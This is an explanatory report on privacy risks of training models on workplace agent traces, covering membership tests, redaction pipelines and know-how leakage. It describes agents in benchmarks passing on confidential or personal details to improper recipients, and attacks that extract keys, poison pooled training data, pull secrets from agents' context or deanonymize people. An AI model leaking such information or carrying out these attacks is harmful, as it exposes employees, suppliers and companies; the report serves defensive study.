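After supervised fine-tuning, a tester can check how probable the training text has become, but this signal can be weak. Dai and colleagues studied Tulu 3, an open model with published training data. They tried to distinguish WildChat conversations used in its later training stages from conversations the developers had held out. Even with full access to the model's internal state, the best AUROC was 0.605, where 0.5 is chance.

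Reinforcement learning with checked rewards has no fixed text to test, since the model learns from its own attempts. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead compared a model before and after this training to see whether it solved a task more often and how much its attempts had changed. This gave an AUROC of around 0.8 on maths problems and around 0.7 on tool-use data, the closest of these tests to agent work. The tester needs the weights of both versions, and the signal is weaker for tasks the model could already solve. Dai and colleagues found that such training could change a model's behaviour on the questions it had practised without strengthening the usual signals based on the probability of the answer.

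In on-policy distillation, a student model attempts a task and a teacher model guides it by supplying its own probabilities for each next token. The teacher may see a confidential answer that the student never sees, so a vendor could use this method to keep an employee's corrections out of the student's input. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the student can still reveal which records the teacher used. For one maths model, the standard test on the confidential answer gave an AUROC of 0.516, barely better than guessing, so an auditor who ran only that test would have cleared the model. Across 15 models, a new test based on fresh attempts by the student averaged 0.875, against 0.614 for the best existing test on each model.

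To run the new test, the tester must have the full record, see the student's token probabilities and train comparison models on similar data. The membership studies differ in their data and in what the tester can see, so comparing their scores doesn't show which training method leaks most.

A vendor can also try to reduce the leak with further training. Szep and colleagues gave their models pairs of continuations, one with the real names and one with the names masked, and trained them to prefer the masked version. The 8-billion-weight model then produced 7 different names instead of 58, and did its main task slightly worse.

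A low count after such training doesn't prove that the information is gone, because later training can make memorized data easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) showed this in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, using 200 email addresses from Enron, an energy company whose staff emails are public. None of the addresses could be guessed from the person's name. The researchers trained three models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses. The share of the 200 addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 gave correctly within ten tries rose from 15.5% to 37.0%. In the two smaller models, it rose from 5.0% to 13.5% and from 0.5% to 5.0%.

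None of the models produced any of the 100 invented addresses used as a control, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before, so the models were not just guessing more freely. The figures come from the stage of training when recall was highest, so they are closer to a worst case than an average. They also cover only one kind of data from one company.

If the effect extends to workplace traces, a vendor that trained a model on the clerk's email this year could make that email easier to recover by training the model on harmless data next year. The vendor would then have to run a privacy test after the last round of training and repeat it after every update.

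### What outsiders have recovered

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models leak credentials. They fine-tuned three open models to predict all of the text in code containing real API keys, which programs use to access other programs. The code included 100 keys from each of five providers. The simulated attacker saw only the models' written output but could supply code similar to the original. Direct queries recovered an average of 28 to 44 of every 100 keys, depending on the model, and a more elaborate method recovered 35 to 49. Results varied widely by provider, from 5 of 100 keys to 65.

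They also tested three models already in use, including GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and report that all three produced keys matching ones on public GitHub pages. They did not check whether the keys still worked. The test can't measure what share of the keys was recovered, because outsiders don't know how many were in the training data, but it shows that a commercial model can still output a credential after its full training.

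Ko and colleagues report extracting long passages from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 at rates of up to 22.2% over 500 prompts, without any knowledge of its training data. One passage the model reproduced was the start of Psalm 23, which must appear in many places online, whereas a supplier's email would normally appear in only a few traces.

Pooling adds another risk, because a participant may be the attacker. Furukawa and Oprea simulated a contributor who adds 50 rigged examples to a training set of about 5,000. For one model, the share of other people's questions that the contributor could later recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%. Existing filters missed most of the rigged examples. In two further tests with 100 rigged examples, increasing the number of honest records from 2,500 to 10,000 hardly changed the rate.

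Loss masking cut the recovery rate with rigged data from 6.07% to 0.77% for a Llama model trained on coding and maths questions. The attack targeted the questions, so the effect of loss masking on the agent's own text is unknown.

### How far the tests carry over

These tests may exaggerate the danger because researchers plant the secrets and repeat them. In the screenshot experiment, canaries made up as much as 46% of the training examples, a share no sensible trainer would accept. Zhao and colleagues trained each model on small sets of code in which every example contained a key. Schwarzschild and colleagues say their results don't show how likely a model is to reveal private records that occur naturally in training data.

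Studies of real data also have problems. The Enron emails have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them many times. Szep and colleagues found that some differently worded prompts produced over ten times as many different names as their standard test, and they conclude that the standard test underestimates memorization. But with the most productive prompt, their 1-billion-weight model produced 17,282 different names that appear in the hospital letters before fine-tuning and 17,725 after it, so almost all of the extra names that prompt produced over the standard test must be guesses.

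On this evidence, a detail that appears in one trace and never in the agent's own text is probably hard to extract from a model trained with a mask. A credential that appears in many traces is a real danger, especially if the agent writes it without a visible source. The risk in cases between these two will remain unclear until somebody plants canaries in full workplace traces.

A model that passed all of these tests could still be part of a system that harms privacy. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have focused too narrowly on memorization. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences, 92% covered memorized training data or cryptographic protection of chats. Far fewer covered agents that pass on what they read, or models that infer personal details from harmless text and gather scattered facts about someone.

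Pooling traces creates the most obvious of these other dangers. If every company copies its traces to one trainer, a break-in or a court order there would expose the complete text, regardless of what the model had memorized. The finished agent also handles new private information every day. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's harmless answers can carry information about a secret in its context even when it correctly refuses to reveal the secret. An adversary trained to exploit this recovered full Social Security numbers from realistic agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cleaning the training data would not have protected those numbers, because they were in the agents' context.

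## Removing names, credentials and other identifiers from traces

De-identification means removing or replacing the details that point to a person or an organisation. It is the most direct way to protect the supplier's clerk, because a model can't memorize a name that is missing from its training data. A vendor can add this step without changing how it trains its models, but it protects only the details that a person or program finds.

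The search has to cover the whole trace, including text that no person typed. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent. Statements that print debugging information caused 73.5% of the accidental credential exposures they found. Programmers print this information for their own use, but agent software passes it to the model as an observation, so it enters the trace.

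### The steps of a redaction pipeline

A thorough pipeline runs several checks, because each finds things that the others overlook. The table follows the invoice trace through them.

| Step | Effect on the invoice trace | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns and checksums | Finds the account number, and the access token if it has a known format | The clerk's name has no fixed pattern |
| Learned detector | Finds the clerk's name | It may miss a nickname or initials |
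| Language-model review | Notices indirect clues, such as a remark about the clerk's sick leave | A model outside the company would see the raw trace |
| Surrogates | Puts a false name and account number in place of the real ones | The two copies of the account number may no longer match |
| Whole-trace exclusion | Discards the trace if it counts as confidential | The lesson about replaced invoices goes with it |
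| Human review | Catches some of what the software missed | Nobody has time to read every trace |

Pattern matching looks for strings with a particular shape. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes how Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, uses patterns to find email addresses, payment cards and IBANs, and a language-processing model to find names. Each match gets a confidence score, which for a pattern depends on whether the string passes a checksum, and the user sets the minimum score that counts. To check an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, turns letters into numbers (A becomes 10, B becomes 11) and checks that dividing the result by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. Only about one in 97 random strings of the right shape would pass, so the check rules out most order numbers that happen to look like IBANs.

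Patterns can miss personal data because of small differences in how it is written. IBM's *Managing agent analytics settings* lists patterns for masking personal data in the logs of the company's agent platform, but none for bank accounts. The phone-number pattern would probably catch a German IBAN written in groups of four, but no pattern on the list would match the same IBAN without spaces. A pattern meant for salaries would hide "EUR 4300" but not "4,300 euros".

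Access tokens from large providers often begin with a recognisable prefix, whereas a token from the manufacturer's own accounting system might look like any other random string. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that Presidio does not detect API keys or postal addresses. Unlike names, credentials can be replaced. If the manufacturer replaces every credential its agents used before it hands over the traces, any left in the text will be useless. Deleting credentials from the text is not enough once copies exist. Chen and colleagues found that credentials which developers had removed from 107 public projects remained in more than 50 independent copies.

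A learned detector is a model trained on text in which personal details are marked, so it can use the surrounding words to recognise a name. OpenAI has released one called Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It has 1.5 billion weights and looks for eight kinds of detail, including names, account numbers and secrets.

A general language model can then read the whole trace and look for clues that fit none of these categories. It can also find more of the ordinary identifiers. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), GPT-4o found 95% of the personal details in synthetic medical text, and Privacy Filter found 82%. But sending raw traces to an outside model discloses them to its provider, so a company would have to run the model itself or trust the provider.

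After finding an identifier, the pipeline can delete it or replace it with either a placeholder, such as "NAME", or a surrogate, which is an invented value of the same type. Surrogates keep the text natural. They also help hide identifiers that the detector missed, because a reader can't easily tell a leftover real name from the invented ones around it.

Surrogates have to be consistent, though. The supplier's account number appears in both the email and the payment order, perhaps with spaces in only one of them. If each copy gets a different false number, the trace will show an agent paying an account that the supplier never gave, and a model could learn to do the same. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) points out that Presidio can insert codes or numbered placeholders but not consistent, realistic substitutes.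 A trainer therefore needs other software for this step. Replacing the amounts would be even harder, because the false amounts would have to differ by exactly what the employee told the agent to reclaim, and both would have to stay below the approval limit.

Some traces are sensitive because of the task itself, such as drafting a dismissal letter, and a trainer can only discard them.

Human reviewers can't read everything that remains. The coding records in *TrajLong* average about 82,600 tokens, or very roughly 60,000 words, which would take a person about four hours to read. Reviewers can check a random sample instead. If they read 300 traces and find no identifiers, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the traces contain one, provided they overlook nothing. Reading 300 traces of that length would take about 1,200 hours, and almost 1,000 traces in a collection of 100,000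 could still contain an identifier.

### How many identifiers get through

Recall is the share of real identifiers that a detector finds. If each trace contains 20 identifiers and a detector with 99% recall misses each one independently, a trace has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of ending up fully clean. Across 100,000 such traces, the detector would miss about 20,000 of the two million identifiers. For 99% of the traces to be fully clean, it would need a recall of about 99.95%.

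Misses aren't independent. A detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again, so the missed identifiers may be concentrated in fewer traces than this calculation suggests. But the same name or token can then survive in many copies, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorize it. An easy precaution is to search the whole collection for every value the detector found anywhere. This would also catch a token that the filter missed only in the agent's own text.

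Measured recall is far below 99%. Uppala tested Privacy Filter on public datasets and found recall of 85% on a general collection of synthetic personal data, 84% on English customer-support text and 49% on English financial text. In the financial text, the filter tended to miss details in ordinary sentences, such as an employer's name. At 85% recall, only about 4% of traces with 20 identifiers would have every identifier removed, and 300,000 identifiers would remain in 100,000 such traces.

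Privacy Filter had lower recall in *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), at 64 to 67% on legal and medical text, compared with 68 to 72% for the detector that paper introduces. *REDACT* (2026) compared tools on the details it classes as highly sensitive. Presidio found 7% of them, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as part of a number. The results for highly sensitive details are rough because raters in the benchmark's own checks had trouble agreeing on how sensitive a detail is.

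Some of these figures probably understate how much redaction would remove. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the detector marked exactly the right characters, so a name marked together with the comma after it was scored as a miss, even though redaction would have removed the name. But none of these benchmarks consists of agent traces, which mix emails with code, file paths and error messages. Detectors might do worse on traces, and we can't tell from the published tests how much worse.

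A company can catch more identifiers by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also deletes more harmless text. On the medical text, about two thirds of what Privacy Filter marked was not personal data, according to the benchmark. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) instead limits false alarms, tuning each detector to wrongly flag a given kind of detail in only 0.1% of 100,000 WildChat conversations. That setting suits a live chat service, but a company training workplace agents might accept many more false alarms.

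Training a detector on the company's own documents may help more. In Uppala's experiments, a smaller model trained on 500 labelled examples did better than Privacy Filter on both the general data and the financial text. The comparison favours the smaller model, because it got credit for marking any part of a detail. Still, the manufacturer could probably label 500 emails in a few days.

### Tencent's three layers

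*TrajLong*, by researchers at Tencent and two universities, gives the fullest published account of an industrial pipeline. The researchers used traces of real software-development and workplace tasks, collected with the users' knowledge and authorization, and protected the traces in three ways.

- They replaced personal identifiers, credentials and details of the computing environment, such as file paths and internal web domains, with random surrogates. The search covered user messages, observations, reasoning and tool arguments, and a repeated value received the same surrogate throughout a trace.
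- They discarded every trace that contained a prominent company identifier or involved internal documents.
- They had a language model assess whether each task involved sensitive personal information or a confidential company project, and discarded the traces it flagged.

The first layer used patterns, contextual checks, lists of permitted values and checksums. *TrajLong* mentions neither a learned detector nor human review for privacy, so it is unclear how well this layer found names.

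After filtering, the team had 127,153 coding records and 159,017 web search records for training, with about 10.5 billion tokens in each set. These counts include repeated uses of the same record, so there are fewer distinct traces. Neither set covers work like the invoice task, and the manufacturer's trace would probably fail at the second layer because it involves an internal accounting system. Tencent's pipeline therefore protects companies largely by leaving out the work most specific to them, which is also the work where the case for using real traces is strongest.

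The quality filters have a similar effect on failures. They keep traces in which the agent recovers from an error, and the language model that scores quality rates recovery as especially valuable. But they drop a trace if more than 70% of its tool responses are errors, if the agent makes the same call four times in a row, or if the reviewing model rates the workflow as incomplete. The invoice trace would pass the error limit because only one of its tool calls failed, but a trace in which the agent kept failing until the employee gave up would not pass. The team also rewrote users' instructions to make them clearer, which must have removed some of the vagueness that developers find hard to simulate.

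The researchers converted the traces into exercises in which a model had to reproduce an earlier search result, combine evidence from several documents or work out what a file contained after a series of edits. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of these exercises and 30 billion tokens of ordinary code, books and web text, and then fine-tuned it. It solved 54.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark. A model given only the same fine-tuning solved 42.1%. On a harder version of the benchmark, the score rose from 24.2% to 36.4%.

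This result can't be attributed to the traces alone, because the comparison model also wasn't trained on the 30 billion tokens of ordinary text. Converting the traces into exercises contributed little on this benchmark, since training on unconverted traces gave 53.6%. So heavily filtered traces can be part of a successful training run, but how much they add is unknown.

*TrajLong* also doesn't report how many identifiers the pipeline missed or how many traces each layer discarded. In its comparison with "raw" traces, "raw" means not turned into exercises, and the paper never compares redacted with unredacted data. Any missed identifiers would matter more than usual because this stage of training used no loss mask and some exercises required the model to repeat observations word for word.

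### Releasing less, or redacting at home

At the other extreme, a company can publish traces without any of their text. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released a record of 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers, with more than 430,000 tool calls. The release leaves out all user messages and all tool inputs and outputs, but keeps the length of each text, token counts, timestamps and stable pseudonyms for users and projects.

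This is enough for their purpose of making coding agents cheaper and faster to run. In the data, for instance, tool calls longer than a minute are 4% of all calls but take up 85% of total tool running time. But a model can't learn to fix a bug from the length of an error message. If the manufacturer released its invoice trace in this form, a reader would learn that the agent made three tool calls and that the employee then wrote a message, but not that the payment was wrong.

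Community tools try to keep the text and clean it before it leaves the user's computer. Hugging Face recommends one for the coding agent Pi that removes known secrets, runs the secret scanner TruffleHog and a language-model review, and uploads only the sessions that pass. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* describes a similar tool for more than 50 agents. The tool removes file paths, usernames and secrets locally, shows the donor what it removed and sends nothing until the donor confirms. A maintainer reviews the trace before publication.

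Trace Commons accepts only sessions on public, openly licensed projects and rules out private or client code. This restriction probably protects people more than any of the filters do, because most of the files an agent reads in such a project are already public. A company that adopted the same tool for its accounts department would lose this protection. It would also depend on employees to notice other people's details, and a developer who knows their project well may not know which facts about a supplier are sensitive.

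### Recognising people from what remains

Even a perfect detector would leave clues such as a person's job, writing style and the dates of events. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of people in the United States. A language model that can search the web makes it much easier to identify people from such clues, because it can read a long text, guess who someone is and check the guess without anyone writing special software.

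Researchers have tried to identify the speakers in 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, which Anthropic published in anonymised form in December 2025. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) took 24 interviews that mentioned specific research projects and identified the speaker in 6 of them by matching the projects to publications. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) identified 9 of 33 scientists. Both tests concentrated on people whose work is public. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under several rounds of checking. Anthropic has not published the true identities, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the matches are wrong or how many speakers the models missed.

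To measure exactly how often models can identify people, Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on the discussion site Reddit. They removed personal names and other direct identifiers, then asked 15 model configurations to name each speaker. The five best were right about 47 to 48% of the time. Three models with openly available weights identified 15 to 28% of the speakers without searching the web. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 89 to 97% of the answers they marked as highly confident were correct, so an attacker could discard the rest and keep a fairly reliable list.

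Further redaction gave limited protection. Wen and Li masked named entities, such as companies and places, in a sample of the interviews that models had identified. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Replacing the identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy by half, though several models found contradictions with online information and treated them as transcription errors.

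These results overstate the risk for most people. Everyone in the set of 822 had a public web page, and the interviews drew on facts from those pages. The 85.3% is the share of identifiable interviews for which at least one of several attackers succeeded. The supplier's clerk may have so little presence online that a web search would find nothing to match.

For workplace traces, however, the most dangerous attacker may be someone who already knows about the recorded events and doesn't need to search the web. For example, someone at another company in the pool that deals with the same supplier might remember that in March the supplier replaced an invoice for 4,300 euros with one for 3,900, and would know which clerk handles such things. *TraceLab* contains no text but is open to a similar attack, because someone could compare its timestamps with the public record of when a developer saved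 code. Writing style could also identify people in real traces, but the test interviews can't show how much because a model wrote them all.

Anyone who can read the traces could re-identify the people and companies in them. This includes the trainer's staff, other participants and, after publication, the public. Customers who can only query the finished model would first have to extract a passage from it. A vendor that keeps its traces private therefore faces a smaller risk of re-identification than Hugging Face users who publish theirs.

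Attacks can also guide redaction. Wen and Li describe earlier methods in which a simulated attacker repeatedly guesses who wrote a text and another model rewrites the passages that gave the writer away. They add that a successful attacker's searches can help locate the phrases to remove. In the invoice trace, such a method might make the date less precise but keep the order of events, which is all an agent needs to learn which invoice is valid. The trace would still contain company know-how, and text that withstands these attacks may still not count as anonymous in law.

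### Screenshots

Screenshots in agent traces are harder to redact than text because the software has to find each private detail in the image and cover the right area. For *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent traces on Android phones and PCs, marked the private information by hand, and tested whether eight models could find it.

The models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained something private 89.0% of the time on phones and 63.3% on PCs. They were much worse at locating each private item, finding an average of 52.9% on phones and 13.5% on PCs, where windows are crowded and several private details often appear at once. An item counted as located only if the model read the text almost perfectly and its box closely overlapped the marked area, so redacting with larger boxes might hide more than these figures suggest. Even so,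 the detectors are far from usable without human help on PCs, where most accounts departments work.

Covering the private areas also makes the screenshots less useful. On 970 phone screenshots where the next action was a click, Gemini 3.1 Pro clicked the right place 97.9% of the time with the originals, 77.5% with black boxes over the private areas and 78.6% with false text in them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 96.5% to 70.6% with black boxes and 72.7% with false text. Wang and colleagues also compared the plans each model made for the next step from the altered and original screenshots. False text changed the plans more than black boxes did, perhaps partly because a plan that repeats a false name looks different from the original even if it is equally sensible.

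These tests cover agents that see redacted screens while working. A model trained on many redacted screens might learn to cope with the black boxes, but it might also learn to expect them on real screens.

### Whether redacted traces remain useful

IBM's settings show the trade-off in a commercial product. A customer can mask only the details that match a pattern, or redact all user inputs and agent outputs. With full redaction, IBM switches off draft evaluation, the feature that tests an agent before release, because the tests are unreliable without the trace details. Live measurements of answer quality and tool quality also suffer. IBM recommends selective masking instead. Either setting applies only to new traces, so older logs, which a trainer might ask for first, stay unchanged.

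Labels that look like bookkeeping can be essential for working out what went wrong. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used logs of failed tasks in which several agents had worked together. A method that reads the whole log at once identified the agent responsible in 54.3% of cases. After the researchers removed the agents' names from the log, it succeeded in 4.2%, and two other methods dropped to zero. The drop is unsurprising, because a method can't name an agent whose name is gone, but it shows why a pipeline should replace such labels with stable pseudonyms. "Agent A" and "Agent B" preserve the record of who did what and reveal no more about anyone than a blank does. The employee and the clerk in the invoice trace also need distinct pseudonyms, because a model has to tell them apart to learn whose instructions to follow.

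Moderately redacted data seem to work well for finding failures, since most agent failures don't depend on the customer's name. OpenAI predicted its models' misbehaviour from de-identified conversations, and the typical prediction was still fairly close.

In principle, good surrogates should do little harm to training. An agent learning to pay the latest invoice doesn't need the clerk's real name, and it has to copy the account number from the email whether that number is real or false. Mistakes in the redaction are more likely to do damage. If a detector mistakes the replaced invoice's number for a phone number and masks it, the trace no longer shows which invoice was valid. If a pipeline changes an amount from 4,300 to 6,300 without adjusting the approval rule, the agent appears to break the rule, and a model might learn that this is allowed. Discarding whole traces can remove a kind of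 task from the data entirely, and surrogates can't restore it.

No published experiment appears to have measured these losses for agent traces. A company could measure them by training one model on its original traces and another on the redacted set, then counting how many new tasks each completes. A third model, trained on redacted versions of every trace, including those the redacted set leaves out, would show how much of the loss comes from replacing details and how much from discarding whole traces. The company would have to run the test in-house because it requires the unredacted traces.

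## Company know-how that remains after identifiers are removed

Even if every identifier were removed from the invoice trace, it would still show that invoices under 5,000 euros skip second approval. That rule is confidential because a fraudster who knew it could send the manufacturer false invoices for 4,900 euros.

### What counts as know-how

Procedural know-how is information about how to do a job, such as formulas, thresholds, approval rules and the steps that recover from an error. It is harder to find than personal data or credentials because it has no typical form. The figure "5,000", for example, can be a secret limit in one sentence and a price in the next. A company can replace a leaked token, but not a leaked pricing formula. Surrogates (made-up values that replace the real ones) don't solve the problem, because an agent trained on them would learn a false threshold as if it were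 real.

Tests for memorization check for specific text, so they could miss leaked know-how. A model might learn to send invoices under 5,000 euros straight to payment without stating that limit in its output. A customer could still work out the limit by giving the model invoices of different sizes.

### How much a trace gives away

In *RedAct* (unrelated to the detection benchmark *REDACT*), Xu, He and Fung (2026) measured how much know-how an outsider can take from traces. They collected 75 long tasks from seven fields, including finance and chemistry, and 154 skills containing the formulas, thresholds and checks the tasks require. One agent did the tasks with the skills. Other agents then tried the same tasks with help drawn only from the first agent's traces. This help took one of three forms: a skill written from the traces by a single model, a skill refined by several models over repeated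 rounds, or similar traces added to the agent's prompt.

Xu and colleagues express the benefit as normalized skill transfer:

transfer = (s_trace − s_none) / (s_skill − s_none)

Each s is the average share of a task's checks that an agent passes with help from the traces, with no help, or with the original skills. A transfer of 0% means the traces didn't help, and 100% means they helped as much as the original skills. Averaged over six models, agents passed 68.0% of the checks with no help, 73.7% with skills refined from the traces, and 76.5% with the original skills, so transfer was 5.7/8.5, or 67.1%. The weakest method, putting traces into the prompt, had a transfer of 44.7%. *Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He et al., 2026) also found that ordinary traces can expose proprietary procedures.

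To prevent this, Xu and colleagues had a model read the owner's skills and list the key items to protect. A person merged duplicates, and another model then rewrote the agent's messages and tool calls to describe the listed items only in general terms. Transfer then fell to −5.9% or lower, which means agents did slightly worse with the rewritten traces than with no traces.

The rewritten traces kept 91.0 to 96.6% of the evidence an auditor would check automatically, such as final answers and tool names. Two human raters gave them an average of 6.48 out of 10 for usefulness in an audit. On that scale, a 5 or 6 means a reader can roughly follow the agent but can't locate specific errors. Being unable to locate errors would be a serious loss in a failure trace, because a trainer needs to know where the agent went wrong.

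The protection was also incomplete because the rewritten traces still contained 29.4% of the key items. On the 17 hardest tasks, skills that a single model wrote from the rewritten traces retained about 39% of the original skills' benefit, compared with about 53% when it used the original traces. The other two methods gave no benefit on those tasks after rewriting.

A procedure can survive the rewriting. In one published example, an agent had analysed why a lake was warming, and the rewriting replaced its script with the words "created analysis script". But the script's output still included a table of factor loadings, from which a statistician could identify the method. Workplace agents also often read a company's rules in documents returned by tools, which the rewriting would leave unchanged because it covers only the agent's own turns.

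The rewriter relied heavily on the list of key items. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a rewriter that had no list, transfer through skills written by a single model was 51.6%, compared with −36.6% when the rewriter had the list. In the benchmark, the list was easy to produce because the skills already set out the know-how. The manufacturer may have no such document. Its accounts staff might never have written down how they treat replaced invoices until one of them corrected the agent. A company could list the formulas it knows to be valuable, but probably not every habit that a competitor could learn from its traces.

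*RedAct* also adds watermarks to traces in the form of harmless behaviours, such as checking the computer's setup before starting work. When prompted with a set phrase, small models fine-tuned on marked traces showed the two simplest behaviours in 93.6 to 100% of test runs, compared with at most 1.9% for models without that fine-tuning. A watermark could help the manufacturer show that someone had trained on its traces without permission (unless they had removed the marks first), but it would not make the approval rule secret again.

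### The procedure is often the lesson

Negative transfer is a success for a company that publishes traces so that others can audit its agent, but it is close to a failure for one that wants to train on them, because the trainer wants the transfer that the owner wants to prevent. The approval rule in the invoice trace presents the same conflict, since it is both a company secret and something useful for a model to learn. Tencent's pipeline avoids this conflict only by discarding traces of internal work.

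The experiment doesn't prove that rewritten traces are useless for training, because the agents received the know-how through their prompts and worked on the same tasks that the traces recorded. Fine-tuning on many rewritten traces might still teach a model general habits, such as checking its results, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Whether general lessons are enough

Perhaps companies could keep their procedures private and share only general lessons. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) stored a coding agent's experience as notes in four forms, from a full record of commands and outputs to a short general lesson that mentions no specific files. On each new benchmark, the agent received the three most relevant notes from other benchmarks. With GPT-5-mini, the average score over six benchmarks was 52.3% without notes, 53.4% with full records and 56.0%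 with general lessons. Full records lowered the score on two of the six, sometimes because the agent copied commands that didn't fit the new task. Most of the benefit came from routines such as inspecting the code first and testing the result, and only 5.5% came from specific algorithms.

*STRATA* (2026) is less favourable to general lessons, calling them "safer but weaker" than concrete procedures. It also shows why concrete procedures can be dangerous. In a simulated science environment, an agent retrieved the procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100. An agent without memory solved the same task.

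How well the proposal works depends on how specific the lesson is. The most general lesson in the invoice trace is to check, before paying an invoice, whether a later one replaces it. Any company could use this lesson, and it reveals nothing about the manufacturer. But developers don't need private traces for such general lessons. An experienced accountant could supply this one, and the lessons in *Memory Transfer Learning* came from benchmarks.

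Suppose metal suppliers routinely send a provisional invoice and replace it once they have weighed the delivery. An agent that knew this would make fewer mistakes, and a developer outside the trade might never think of it. If every firm in the sector follows the practice, no single firm loses much by revealing it. Pooling companies' logs is most attractive for lessons like this one. The trainer would first have to establish that the practice is common, though, because one that appears in two companies' logs could be a private arrangement between them.

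The 5,000-euro threshold is the most sensitive of these lessons and the least useful to other companies. At a company with a limit of 1,000 euros, an agent that had learned the manufacturer's figure would skip approvals it needed. Even if secrecy were not a concern, a trainer should remove the number and teach the agent to look up the local limit. Removing settings that each company chooses for itself can both protect the company and improve the agent's training.

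Protecting a company's know-how conflicts with training on it when the know-how would work just as well for a competitor. If several companies pool their logs, a pricing formula or a method for screening drug compounds may be valuable to the others precisely because one company spent years developing it. Removing the details would protect that company but take away most of what the others could learn.

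Where the details are less essential, a trainer could test whether more general wording still works. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used such a test for a coding agent that runs inside a company and asks an outside model for advice. A teacher model rewrote the agent's questions to describe private code by its role and type instead of its name. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it contained fewer private names and the repair still succeeded when they reran it with the new answer. After training on these rewrites, the agent revealed an average of 1.20 private names per question, down from 4.42. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the adviser, the share of issues solved fell from 40.6% to 22.4% when the researchers left out the rerun.

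A similar test could show whether an invoice agent learns as well from "below the approval limit" as from "under 5,000 euros". It would not show that the new wording is safe, because Jiang and colleagues count only names that appear literally, and a description without names can still reveal a procedure.

### Norms for passing information on

Neither test determines who should receive a lesson. One way to approach that question is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its setting. Sending sensitive text is therefore not a violation in itself, as *Capable but Careless* (2026) explains. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow by five features: whom the information concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is passed on (the transmission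 principle).

The supplier's clerk sends bank details to the manufacturer so that it can pay an invoice, which is ordinary and proper. If the manufacturer passes the same details to a vendor to train a product for other customers, the sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed, and the norm that made the original email proper doesn't cover the new use. The same reasoning applies to know-how. For example, a manager may tell a new employee the approval rule, but the employee may not tell a supplier.

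*CI-Work* tests whether agents follow such norms in 125 simulated office tasks. An agent might have to write an update for a manager after searching emails, chats and documents. The search returns four items that the recipient needs and four that would be improper to share, including business secrets such as the lowest price a company would accept in a negotiation. Across nine models, the share of tasks in which the agent disclosed at least one improper item ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. Agents that passed on more of the needed information generally also leaked more. DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest leak rate, passed on only 53% of what recipients needed, while Grok-3, which had the highest, passed on 95%.

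Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues also told GPT-5 to consider the sender, the recipient and each item before acting. This only reduced the share of tasks with a violation from 27.8% to 22.1%, and the share of necessary information GPT-5 conveyed fell from 93.0% to 84.9%.

Newer models still make these mistakes. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked something.

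On average, the agents leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. They were better at protecting details that are widely recognised as sensitive. The benchmark doesn't cover company know-how, but an approval rule looks even less like a secret than a personal preference does, so agents may protect it poorly too. One way Guo and colleagues provoked leaks was by asking for a reusable template, because agents then tend to carry over details from the particular case. A trainer who asks a model to turn a trace into a general lesson makes much the same request.

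### Letting a model choose which traces to share

A company with 100,000 traces would need a model to do most of the sorting. A model that only reviews traces might do better than the agents in these tests, which also had a task to finish. Three office employees checked the labels in *CI-Work* by judging whether it was proper to share each item. Their answers agreed with the model-generated labels 82.5 to 95.0% of the time, and with one another 81.0 to 88.5% of the time. Real traces would probably be harder to judge, because a model had already revised the *CI-Work* items that seemed ambiguous.

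People often disagree about such cases, so there isn't always a correct answer for a reviewer to find. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people agreed 78.4% of the time on whether an agent's message leaked private information. Training small agents on these judgements still brought them closer to people's norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) instead keeps the model out of the decision, partly because models' judgements of such norms can change with small variations.

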